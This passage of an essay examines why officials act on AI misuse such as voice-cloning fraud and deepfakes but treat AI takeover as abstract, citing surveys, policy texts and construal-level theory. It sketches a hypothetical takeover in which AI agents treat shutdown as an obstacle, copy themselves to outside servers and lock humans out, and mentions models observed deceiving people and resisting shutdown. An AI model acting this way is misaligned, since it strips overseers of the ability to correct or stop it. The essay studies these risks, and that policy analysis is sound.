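# Why officials may find AI misuse concrete and AI takeover abstract: psychological distance, present bias and electoral time horizons

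## The two kinds of harm and the explanation in seven claims

Criminals already use artificial intelligence (AI) to imitate voices, forge intimate pictures and write malicious code. Some researchers, and a smaller number of politicians, also warn that future AI systems could permanently escape human control. Officials who hear about both often seem readier to act on the crimes. One explanation draws on two ideas from psychology: construal-level theory, which holds that people think of distant things in abstract terms, and present bias, the extra weight people give to what happens now. It adds an idea from political science, the short time horizons that elections and budgets impose.

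Misuse is harm that people cause by using an AI system for a bad end, such as to commit fraud, make fake intimate images, launch a cyberattack or get help with a weapon. For example, a caller might clone a young woman's voice and persuade her father to wire money for a lawyer she does not need. The case has an offender, a victim and a sum of money, and the police have a procedure for recording it.

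In an AI takeover, AI systems gain power that humans cannot take back. Suppose a company hands its servers, payments and security to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step direction. The agents come to treat shutdown as an obstacle to their task, copy themselves to machines the company does not own, and use its money and passwords to lock everyone else out. If that happened at enough firms and ministries at once, people might be unable to undo it.

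Official texts usually use the term "loss of control", which does not mean quite the same thing as "AI takeover". If a system escapes its operator's control for an afternoon, that is a loss of control but far from a takeover. A House of Lords Library briefing for members of the UK Parliament's upper house distinguishes passive from active loss of control, following the International AI Safety Report, a review that 30 countries commissioned. In the passive form, people stop overseeing AI systems properly because the decisions are too fast or too opaque, or because they trust the systems too much. In the active form, the systems themselves undermine human control. The briefing also acknowledges that someone might build an uncontrollable system on purpose, so loss of control can overlap with misuse.

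Officials are elected politicians, ministers and the civil servants who write rules and budgets, from a township supervisor in Michigan to a European Commission lawyer in Brussels. Most studies sample only one such group, or none. A capability timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, for instance an even chance by 2032 that they can do any desk job. Harm may come long after AI systems reach that level, or never.

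### The seven claims

1. Officials treat misuse as concrete and AI takeover as abstract.
2. Takeover is psychologically farther away than misuse. Psychological distance is how far something feels from oneself, here and now.
3. Distance makes thought more abstract. The technical term for how abstractly or concretely the mind represents a thing is its construal level.
4. Officials give less urgency and less support to what they think of abstractly.
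5. Present bias leads officials to postpone costly prevention, since the costs fall now and the benefits come later.
6. Elections and budgets shorten the horizon further, because a result that arrives after the next vote can neither help nor hurt the official who paid for it.
7. Shorter capability timelines would weaken all of this by bringing takeover nearer.

Claim 1 is the observation to be explained, and if it is false, little is left to explain. Claims 2, 3 and 4 form a chain from distance through abstraction to inaction, which fails if any of them is false. Present bias and electoral cycles could cause inaction even if that chain fails, since an official could picture a takeover vividly and still leave the problem to her successor. The prediction in claim 7 holds only to the extent that distance in time causes the neglect. Officials who neglect takeover because they dislike regulation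 in general would probably still neglect it if forecasts put it ten years sooner.

Claim 1 is about how officials think, and laws and speeches are indirect evidence of that. A usable sign of concreteness is whether an official text specifies who must do what, by when, and to prevent which harm. A declaration that a risk deserves more study is still abstract, even if its wording is grave.

### The renamed institutes and the laws on misuse

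The evidence that best supports claim 1 comes from two government bodies that test AI models. The UK set up its AI Safety Institute at the international summit it hosted in November 2023. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, tied the new name to risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also set up a criminal misuse team in the institute to work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. All the examples in the release are cases of misuse, and it does not mention loss of control.

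The United States followed in June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directs the center's evaluations towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Neither a biological attack nor an AI takeover can be demonstrated in advance, but a tester can show that a model has an ability the attack would need, or that it tries to avoid its own shutdown. The word "demonstrable" therefore doesn't by itself favour misuse, and the department chose to leave shutdown avoidance out of its examples.

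Legislators also acted on concrete forms of misuse. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made fakes, and requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The British government announced in February 2025 that it would ban owning AI tools optimised for producing images of child sexual abuse.

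The same British government's handling of the most powerful models provides a comparison. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop them. According to the House of Lords Library, ministers had still not published a bill to do this when peers prepared to debate the subject in January 2026, and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had told a committee of MPs the month before that she was considering "specific areas where we may need to act" instead of one large bill. This comparison is the best evidence for claim 1 in the British record, because the party and electoral calendar are the same in both cases.

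It is weaker evidence for the psychology behind claim 1. An AI-assisted biological attack was as much a forecast in 2025 as an AI takeover was, yet officials put it near the top of their lists, so nearness in time cannot be what the listed harms share. All of them have human culprits, and ministries and police forces have dealt with such culprits for decades. The Home Office, for example, already has people who work on fraud. Officials may act where an institution already exists to act through, which would explain their priorities without a theory of abstraction.

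Another explanation is political. Lutnick complained in his statement that "censorship and regulations" had long been justified as national security. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, Carvao (2025) interpreted the American name change as a turn from long-term risk mitigation to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* interpreted the British change similarly. On this view, a minister might fully understand the takeover scenario but judge that falling behind another country would be worse.

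The British institute's work also changed less than its new name suggested. Kyle said on the day of the renaming that the work "won't change". Ten days later, in the written statement published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he repeated the list of crimes and weapons but added that risks might come "from the models themselves", which the country must not ignore. The House of Lords Library describes two of the institute's teams that work on such risks. One designs procedures to stop AI systems from undermining human control, such as having people audit behaviour that an AI monitor has flagged. The other funds research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. So the government spoke to the public mainly about criminals while it kept funding research into loss of control. It seems more likely that officials guessed voters could not picture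 the risk than that they could not picture it themselves.

### Official texts that name loss of control

In the Bletchley Declaration, the countries at the 2023 summit named both kinds of harm in one sentence, writing that substantial risks may arise from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to ...". They called it urgent to understand these risks better and to act on them, but set no duties for either. The declaration is therefore abstract about both misuse and control, in that it doesn't specify who must do what by when. This counts against the view that officials are abstract only about takeover.

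British officials have since gone further in their public statements. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, warned in his annual threat update that autonomous AI systems might one day "evade human oversight and control", according to the House of Lords Library. He said he was not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios, but that it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm. It may matter that his job is largely to think about attacks that have not happened.

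The MP who opened a parliamentary debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI, a campaign group, and the writer of a book on extinction and superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at every mental task), according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. A week later Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in the Lords, wrote that the possibility of such systems "must be taken seriously". Her answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists both help with chemical and biological weapons and loss of control among the institute's concerns. An amendment proposed in March 2026 would give ministers last-resort powers over AI emergencies, including the power to order UK data centres to shut down, and would require the government to report on the possible causes of such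 emergencies, including superintelligence. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a review of the campaign group ControlAI, 11 MPs from three parties backed the amendment, but the House of Commons had not yet considered it when the review appeared.

It is hard to judge how much of this concern is officials' own, because ControlAI advised on the amendment. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, reports that the group briefed over 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year and gathered more than 110 UK lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. The campaign is reporting its own success, and signing a statement is easy for a lawmaker. Still, the figures suggest that takeover need not remain abstract to politicians who are briefed on it.

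The government's definition of loss of control remained loose, whereas police officers have no such trouble defining fraud. When a parliamentarian asked how the technology department defines the term and whether other departments share its definition, the minister Kanishka Narayan began his reply by saying that models might behave "in unintended or unforeseen ways" and that many experts take the possibility seriously, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The US research organisation RAND, which the British government had commissioned to study emergency preparedness, had already recommended in July 2025 that governments agree on a clear definition and on criteria for detecting a case.

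Two texts from outside Britain are stronger evidence against claim 1, because they attach duties to the risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives model developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to assess and reduce four kinds of risk from their most advanced models: mass-casualty weapons, offensive cyber abilities, harmful manipulation and loss of control. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Those risks include a model helping with weapons or evading the control of its developer or user, if the foreseeable result is more than fifty deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars of damage.

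So lawmakers can make loss of control concrete, though they did it partly by reducing its scale. Fifty casualties is comparable to an air crash, and far less severe than AI systems holding power that nobody can take back. The duties are also lighter than those on fake images, since developers must assess, disclose and report, whereas the TAKE IT DOWN Act bans an act outright and makes it punishable by prison. Both texts also cover loss of control alongside weapons and cyberattacks, which may have made the loss-of-control provisions easier to pass.

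### What officials answer in surveys

Surveys get closer to officials' own opinions than institutional names do. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, analysed answers from 1,028 elected officials of US counties, municipalities and townships, 524 of them in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, with the release of ChatGPT falling in between. CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls local officials, drew random samples from places with more than 1,000 residents. Some 57 per cent of the respondents were Republicans and 36 per cent Democrats. The officials rated how AI would affect seventeen things between 2025 and 2050, with each person seeing a random part of the list. These are the harms that a majority expected, both years taken together:

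| Expected effect of AI, 2025–2050 | Share of officials |
|---|---|
| More surveillance | 83% |
| More misinformation | 69% |
| Worse data privacy and security | 64% |
| More political polarisation | 59% |
| Greater probability of a great-power war | 56% |
| Weaker US democracy | 53% |

The list did not include takeover, so the ranking does not show that officials put everyday harms above it. It also left out fraud, cyberattack and help with weapons, and the closest items to misuse were misinformation and data security. The ranking therefore cannot test claim 1 directly. It does include one remote and enormous harm, war between great powers, and more officials expected AI to make that more likely than expected it to cost local jobs (48 per cent). The same topic drew one of the highest shares of "don't know" answers, 24 per cent, just behind international conflicts in general at 26. Officials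 were less sure about the remote harm but no less alarmed by it, which fits poorly with the idea that abstract dangers don't worry them.

Two other results bear on the explanation. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent between the waves, while expectations on the seventeen items showed no statistically significant change. Something other than a change in the harms they expected moved the officials towards regulation. And 57 per cent thought their own government unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years. They saw AI policy of any sort as someone else's job, and Hatz and colleagues warn that the results may not generalise to state or federal policymakers, who are responsible for it.

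For *Governing rapid technological change*, a small European study, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked 29 AI experts more directly about advanced systems, over two rounds in 2024. Only five respondents in each round came from the European Commission or Parliament, and the rest were mostly academics and think-tank staff. Several wrote that near-term and mid-term societal risks worried them more than long-term existential ones. Yet when the panel ranked seven emerging issues, the misalignment and safety risks of advanced models came fourth, with an average rank of 3.76 against 3.38 for the top issue, AI's physical infrastructure. With only about 20 people answering, that gap means little. Asked to pick the most prominent risks to democratic societies, 55 per cent chose the concentration of power in AI companies, a highly abstract risk that is neither misuse nor takeover.

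Another of the panel's answers suggests that abstraction is not the obstacle. Nearly half thought it desirable for safety concerns to severely restrict the development of ever larger models in the next few years, but only about one in ten thought it likely. People can want a measure against a remote danger and still think it is politically hopeless.

Polling of legislators is more limited. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), which YouGov carried out for a network of AI policy professionals, found that 44 per cent of British MPs were optimistic about AI and only 23 per cent were confident that they understood what it meant for citizens and society. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* reports another YouGov poll for the same network, in which 67 per cent of a sample of more than 100 MPs were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. None of these figures compares concern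 about misuse with concern about takeover.

Up to June 2026, before that summer's incidents with AI agents became public, claim 1 holds in a narrower form than the one listed. Officials wrote prohibitions and deadlines for misuse, but mostly statements, research programmes and reporting duties for loss of control. This pattern is fairly strong in Washington's executive branch and in British legislation. It does not hold in California or the EU code, or among the security officials and the minority of parliamentarians who talk quite readily about losing control. Whether officials think this way is largely untested.

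None of these surveys asked officials how psychologically distant misuse or takeover felt to them. The closest evidence is an experiment that Hatz and colleagues report in an appendix. They showed a random part of their sample a short prompt about children born in the official's own community, some of whom might still be alive in 2100, and then asked everyone whether AI would have a positive or negative effect on the country up to that year. Tying 2100 to local children should have made it feel closer. Officials who read the prompt answered 0.12 points more positively on a five-point scale, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.27, so the data are compatible with no effect. The question was about AI in general, not takeover, and we cannot tell from the answers whether the prompt made 2100 feel any closer.

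## Psychological distance: in which senses AI takeover is far away

Claim 2 places takeover at a greater psychological distance from officials than misuse. In *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010), Trope and Liberman, the psychologists who developed the theory, measure this distance from the self in the here and now. An event can be distant in time, space, social relation or likelihood. *Anxiety and Worry about Six Categories of Climate Change Impacts* quotes a simpler version of their definition, in which distance concerns when an event occurs, where, to whom, and whether it occurs at all.

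Psychological distance is measured from the self, so the same event can be close to one person and far from another. A ransomware attack that closes a hospital in Leeds is close to the MP whose voters use it and much farther from a minister in Canberra. Social distance is also measured from the self, and increases from relatives to constituents to strangers and people not yet born.

Likelihood is the least obvious of the four dimensions. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a study of hikers and wildfire, defines hypothetical distance as "the distinction between real and imagined objects and between probable and improbable events". An improbable event, such as a crash on a particular flight, need not seem imaginary in the way a dragon attack does. An official may dismiss AI takeover as improbable or as imaginary. A better probability estimate could change the mind of an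 official who thinks it improbable, but probably not of one who sees it as something from films.

The theory groups the four dimensions together because people seem to react to them in similar ways. Ohio State University's *A Brief Introduction to Construal Level Theory* explains that the distance is called "psychological" because the mind handles time and space alike, though they are very different kinds of information. Overcoming Bias' *Near-Far Summary* quotes Trope and Liberman's caveat that an event long ago need not have happened far away, or to a stranger, or be improbable. The blog itself adds that far aspects of a thing bring other far aspects to mind. If so, an official who hears the date 2045 may judge an event less likely than if she hears 2028, even when the evidence for both is equally good.

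Public argument about AI mixes two of these dimensions, time and likelihood. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public assesses risk, describes critics in 2023 who wanted to push existential risk from AI (a risk to humanity's survival) aside or into the distant future. The journal *Nature* asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and the *Washington Post* called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk". Critics used both points to set the risk aside, though a hypothetical event could still happen as soon as next year.

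### Distance, probability, severity and familiarity

An official may rank takeover below fraud simply because she thinks takeover is unlikely. The usual way to compare uncertain losses is to multiply the size of each loss by its probability. A certain loss of £100 million and a 1 per cent chance of losing £10 billion both have an expected loss of £100 million. If she spends the same amount on preventing each, she has already allowed for the low probability, and her choice is no evidence that distance affected it.

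An official's concern about a harm can be written as *w* × *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability she would state if asked, *L* is the size of the loss, and *w* is any further weight she gives the harm because it feels near or remote. Claim 2 is about *w*. If *w* is 1, her concern matches her own estimates, and if *w* is 0.1, she gives a remote harm a tenth of the concern those estimates call for. Opinion surveys mostly measure *p* or the whole product, so they cannot easily reveal *w*.

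Psychological distance is hard to separate from low probability because the theory counts improbability as a kind of distance. *The Long and Winding Road to Uncertainty*, a study of how spatial distance relates to feelings of uncertainty, describes less likely events as more distant. If every low estimate counted as distance, claim 2 would be true of any official who doubted the forecasts, and it would explain nothing about her beyond that doubt. A fair test would check whether two harms concern the same person differently when she considers them equally likely and equally severe.

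Severity is also separate from distance. For most people, a £200 scam on their own mother is nearer than a war between two distant countries, though the war is far more severe. An unfamiliar harm can also be near, as when a new kind of voice fraud reaches the official's own bank. Takeover is familiar from decades of films but distant, since nobody has lived through one. That familiarity may even add to the hypothetical distance by tying the idea to fiction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as if they were people, raises the contrary possibility that human-like descriptions make speculative agents and minds intuitively vivid, but adds that the specific causal role of such descriptions needs more research.

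### Four harms on the four dimensions

The ratings below are rough judgements for a national legislator, not measurements.

| Harm | Time | Space | Social relation | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake intimate image of a constituent | Near: it is happening now | Near: her own district | Near: a voter who may write to her | Near: such cases exist |
| Scam abroad | Near: it is happening now | Far: another country | Far: strangers who cannot vote for her | Near: such cases exist |
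| AI-assisted pandemic | Unclear: next year, in decades or never | Near: it would spread to her district | Near: her family as well as strangers | Far: no case exists, though pandemics do |
| AI takeover | Unclear, and many people say far | Near: it would reach everywhere | Mixed: it includes her, but the victim is "humanity" | Far: no case exists, and people dispute whether one can |

A scam abroad is misuse, but it is far away on two of the four dimensions of psychological distance. Takeover is arguably near in space, because nobody would be outside it. So misuse is not nearer than takeover on every dimension. The clearest difference between them is in likelihood, and the second clearest is probably in time.

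The social dimension is hard to rate. A takeover would include the official, her children and everyone she knows, which should make it as near as anything can be, but people don't seem to picture it that way. Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper on how to win public support for AI regulation, lists the absence of "self-referential anchors" among the reasons why stories about extinction fail to engage people. A worker can picture losing her job to a machine much more easily than she can picture what she would be doing on the day AI systems took over. The paper also lists exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, which would make advanced AI seem further off than it is. The Centre and its co-authors are trying to mobilise the public, so they have a practical interest in finding that near harms are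 more persuasive, but the point about self-referential anchors follows naturally from the egocentric definition of psychological distance.

An AI-assisted pandemic is the hard case for claim 2. This kind of misuse has never happened, and in the table it differs from takeover mostly in degree. Yet officials treat it as concrete, including the ministers who renamed the British and American institutes.

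An AI-assisted pandemic may feel concrete because only part of it is hypothetical. Every serving legislator remembers a pandemic, and laboratories, pathogens and poisoners all exist, so AI's help is the only new element. Officials have no such memory of an AI takeover, and at best have an analogy. But takeover has real components as well, since coups happen and programs that copy themselves from machine to machine have existed for decades. How hypothetical a harm feels seems to depend on which real events people associate it with, and they readily associate an AI-assisted pandemic with past ones.

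Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, sorted press reports of harm from AI into types of risk. They started from a taxonomy that other researchers had based on the policies of sixteen companies and eight governments, including the European Union, the United States and China. In the sorted reports, help with building chemical or biological weapons falls under "content safety", alongside images of child abuse and sexually harassing messages. The taxonomy had no category for existential risk at any level, so Allaham and colleagues had to add one. An official who sees such help as a problem of forbidden content already has a tool for dealing with it, because a chatbot's instructions for making a weapon can be blocked like an obscene picture.

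Claim 2 is meant to explain concreteness by nearness, so it needs a measure of nearness that doesn't rely on concreteness. It would be circular to argue that the pandemic must be psychologically near because officials speak of it so concretely. One separate measure would be to ask people directly how soon, how likely and how close to home they think each harm is. Several studies of the general public have done part of this.

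### Which harms worry people most

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people from a commercial panel. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced for gender and ideology.

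Some participants read five news headlines with opening text about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the items would differ in content but not in tone. In the third experiment, participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing existential risks, immediate risks and benefits, how likely each was within the next ten years, and how large the impact of each would be if it occurred.

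People rated existential risks clearly lower than immediate ones on capability and likelihood, but about the same on impact. This suggests that the public discounts catastrophe almost entirely because it seems less real, rather than less bad. It is perhaps odd that people rated the impact of human extinction about the same as that of biased decisions and misinformation, but the scale ran only from 1 to 10, so someone who gave misinformation an 8 could rate extinction at most two points higher.

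The likelihood result does not directly support claim 2, because the question covered only a ten-year window. A participant who was certain of a takeover in 2045 should have answered close to 1, as should one who thought a takeover impossible. The average therefore mixes distance in time with disbelief. Neither answer is evidence of the extra weight *w*, since the rating is itself an estimate of probability.

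Hoes and Gilardi's comparison also only partly matches the one between misuse and takeover. Their existential story, that AI systems could escape human control with catastrophic results, is close to takeover. But their immediate risks include biased decisions and lost jobs, which involve no criminal, as well as misuse such as deepfake pornography and misinformation. People may therefore feel closer to bias and unemployment than to takeover without feeling closer to criminal misuse.

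Reading warnings of catastrophe raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after adjustment. Five headlines can therefore make catastrophe seem somewhat more possible, modestly reducing its hypothetical distance, but immediate risks still ranked ahead of it.

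The experiments mainly tested the criticism that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of that. In the second experiment, the warnings lowered the perceived impact of immediate risks by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a result just short of significance after adjustment, but the effect did not reappear in the larger third experiment. In the first, the warnings raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm. In the University of Zurich's press release on the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". The release also presents the result as a contrast between "abstract scenarios" and tangible problems, but the experiments measured neither abstractness nor tangibility.

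News reports of AI harm cover existential risks far less than other risks. Allaham and colleagues collected English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to identify the 16,312 that reported harm from AI. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 per cent of these articles. Societal risks, mainly economic damage and political deception, appeared in 50.6 per cent, and legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy and discrimination, in 32.9 per cent. People who follow the news will therefore rarely read about AI takeover, and mostly as a prediction, but will often read about privacy breaches and job losses.

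The small share of news coverage given to existential risk is a plausible source of hypothetical distance, but there are two reasons to doubt it. The classification was rough. When Allaham and colleagues checked 1,060 summaries by hand, they found that the model had put 14.6 per cent of them in a wrong and irrelevant category. More importantly, content safety, the category that includes child abuse images and weapons, accounted for only 8.3 per cent of articles, barely more than existential risk. Yet officials legislated against AI-made abuse images and listed weapons among their priorities, so a low share of the news cannot by itself make a harm abstract to them.

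### When the public expects advanced AI

American polls mostly don't show that people think advanced AI is decades off, which is evidence against that belief being the main reason takeover feels remote. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of a 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, asked 2,000 people how likely it was that machines would perform almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human by certain dates. The median respondent gave a 54 per cent chance by 2028, 70 per cent by 2038 and 88 per cent by 2068. When GovAI combined the answers by a method used in a 2016 survey of AI researchers, the forecast reached 50 per cent in 2026 for the public and in 2061 for the researchers. An earlier pilot in July 2017 used a different definition and produced similar answers, so the expectation of early arrival predates ChatGPT by at least five years.

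The 54 per cent figure may be unreliable, because people with no idea may well say "fifty-fifty", which would pull the median towards the middle. Respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering gave a median of exactly 50 per cent for the same year. Still, if the public had expected such machines only in their grandchildren's lifetimes, the median would have been lower.

In the same survey, 34 per cent of respondents expected high-level machine intelligence to be harmful on balance, and 12 per cent chose the worst option, extremely bad with possible human extinction. The typical respondent thought the technology more likely than not to arrive within ten years, so most people's doubts were about whether it would do harm rather than whether it would come soon.

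A later American poll found similar expectations about timing. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It defines expert-level AI as performing as well as skilled human experts across many tasks, and superhuman AI as far exceeding the best people at virtually all mental work. According to Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 49 per cent expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five.

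The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and the descriptions that respondents read may have led them to give earlier dates. The descriptions named companies working on such systems and said many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or weeks. But respondents did not simply accept this claim, since Bryson Gillette found that few of them expected the step to happen quickly.

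In the same poll, 66 per cent rated "potential extinction of humanity" a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and an equal share said so of systems becoming impossible to control. People can agree that extinction would be a good reason to stop without thinking it likely. A YouGov poll from March 2025, which the Future of Life Institute also cites, found 37 per cent of adults concerned that AI could end the human race and 74 per cent concerned about power concentrating in technology companies.

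Bryson Gillette scored respondents on their knowledge of what current AI systems can do, and 79 per cent of the high scorers rated extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, against 48 per cent of the low scorers. Just under half of all respondents correctly judged AI's ability to deceive humans, and fewer correctly judged its ability to act against its own shutdown. Part of the hypothetical distance may therefore come from not knowing about abilities that testers have already seen. Respondents who described themselves as advanced or expert tended to answer like the low scorers, so a minister who is briefed confidently may still not have an accurate picture.

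Swedes answered quite differently in a survey reported in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025). Of a random sample of 4,046 adults, 1,026 took part between June and October 2024. They said whether AI would lead to each of six developments and, if so, when. The shares below cover five of the six and combine the survey's narrower time bands.

| Development | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
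|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57.3% | 25.3% | 17.4% |
| Major rise in unemployment | 27.8% | 13.1% | 59.1% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 27.8% | 10.9% | 61.3% |
| AI doing all jobs as well as humans | 13.1% | 15.2% | 71.6% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 9.5% | 24.5% | 66.1% |

The Swedish results are the best evidence for claim 2 among the polls. Two-thirds of respondents thought uncontrollable superintelligence would never come. Of those who thought it would, only 28 per cent expected it within ten years, whereas 72 per cent of those who expected AI to damage democracy thought that would happen within ten. The Swedish question was about something close to takeover itself, while the American questions were only about an ability.

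There are reasons to be cautious about these survey results. "Never" was also the majority answer on democracy and unemployment, only five to seven points behind, so much of the disbelief concerns AI in general. The first question allowed only "will" or "will not", so a respondent who thought a takeover had a one-in-five chance would have answered "will not" and been counted under "never". More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected AI to do all jobs as well as humans, which suggests that many answered by impression. Fors Connolly and colleagues note that even AI researchers' predicted dates depend heavily on how a question is worded. They also found that Swedes who rated their own knowledge of AI highly expected uncontrollable superintelligence somewhat later, the opposite of what the American high scorers' answers would suggest. But the Swedish survey relied on self-assessment,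 which the American results suggest is a poor guide to knowledge.

How distant advanced AI seems to the public depends on what pollsters ask. When asked about broad abilities, many Americans gave dates close to the present, but the most recent poll asked a more technical question and got a later date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026 was asked when an AI model would complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median member of the public said 2037, and the median expert said 2030. The public also expected AI to matter less by 2040 than the experts did, and its view had barely moved in nine months. Laypeople may well be more cautious about a named benchmark than about "expert-level AI" in general. When Fors Connolly and colleagues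 asked about machines beyond human control, most Swedes said this would never happen.

### The climate parallel, and what legislators say

Researchers on climate change have made a similar mistake about distance. For years, they and many campaigners assumed that people failed to act because they saw climate change as a problem for remote places in the far future, and this assumption guided campaigns. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) systematically reviewed the evidence and found that in opinion polls most people see climate change as happening now and close by.

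The objection to that review is that even if most people already see a danger as near, they can still come to see it as nearer. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* cites a study that compared eleven interventions among 59,440 people in 63 countries. The intervention that reduced psychological distance raised belief in climate change as a threat more than any other. Both results can be true. For example, people who already know that their town floods may take the risk more seriously after seeing their own streets on a flood map.

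The parallel with climate change supports the American polls more than it supports an overall conclusion that AI takeover feels near. People can see from temperature readings and burnt houses that climate change is already happening. Until recently takeover had no comparable visible signs, and the public incidents with AI agents in 2026 came after every poll above. The warning against inferring distance from inaction still applies to AI. An official who does nothing about takeover may think it is remote, or may think it is near but someone else's responsibility.

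Of all national legislators, Britain's have come closest to stating their reasons. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an article on AI governance and the global South, a House of Lords committee thought that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from immediate issues. The near-term security risks the committee listed were cyberattack, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation, all forms of misuse. It considered catastrophic risks less likely but would not rule them out.

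Hoes and Gilardi's finding does not resolve the worry about distraction. Their participants could hold two concerns at once without giving up either, but a committee has a limited number of hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also notes that the finding leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and expert attention. A legislator could believe that takeover is possible, imagine it vividly, and still give the hearing to fraud.

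The committee also noted that a catastrophe might arrive without early-warning indicators, which suggests that its members did not regard the subject as fiction. A low estimate of *p* is enough to explain their ranking, without assuming a small *w*.

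## Construal level: whether distance makes people think abstractly

Even if AI takeover feels farther away than misuse, officials may not think about it more abstractly. Claim 3 is that they do, based on the central idea of construal-level theory, that distance makes people think more abstractly. Most published studies supported this idea for about two decades, but larger studies have since failed to find most of the effect.

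### Why distance should leave only the gist

People can think of the same thing at several levels of abstraction. Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction*, give the example of a piece of pie, which is a homemade blueberry pie with a lattice crust at a low construal level and a dessert at a high one. The high-level representation keeps the features that matter most to what the thing is and what it is for. The low-level one keeps the details, but tends not to separate important features from incidental ones.

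According to the theory, which of these levels is more useful depends on distance. People directly experience only themselves, here and now, so to think about another time or place they need a representation that will still be right when the circumstances have changed. A request to "play a CD" works only where people own CDs, but "play some music" works in almost any house and any decade. A person planning for a distant occasion therefore does better to hold on to the gist, because the details will probably be different by then.

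In *Temporal Construal*, Trope and Liberman predicted that the further off an event is, the more people will represent it by "a few abstract features that convey the perceived essence". They later extended the prediction to distance in space, social relation and likelihood. The usual experiments describe the near and the distant event in the same words, so any difference in abstraction must come from the distance rather than from people knowing less about the distant event.

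At a low level of construal, a junior minister responsible for digital policy pictures a voice-cloning scam as a phone call to a retired man in her constituency. He hears his daughter crying, then a stranger claiming to be her solicitor, and he makes two bank transfers before he thinks of ringing her back. At a high level, the minister thinks of the same scam as "AI-enabled fraud" or "a threat to public trust".

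She can also picture a takeover at both levels. At a high level it is "loss of control" or "an existential risk". At a low level it begins when a night-shift engineer at a payroll company finds that his administrator password no longer works. The company's AI agents are running on rented servers in another country, and the finance director discovers that they have been paying the rent from an account unknown to her.

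Claim 3 predicts that the minister will usually think of the scam at the low level and the takeover at the high level, because the takeover is farther away. A simpler possibility is that she lacks details about the takeover whatever its distance, because she has read police reports about scams but never one about a takeover.

### The Behavior Identification Form and the first experiment

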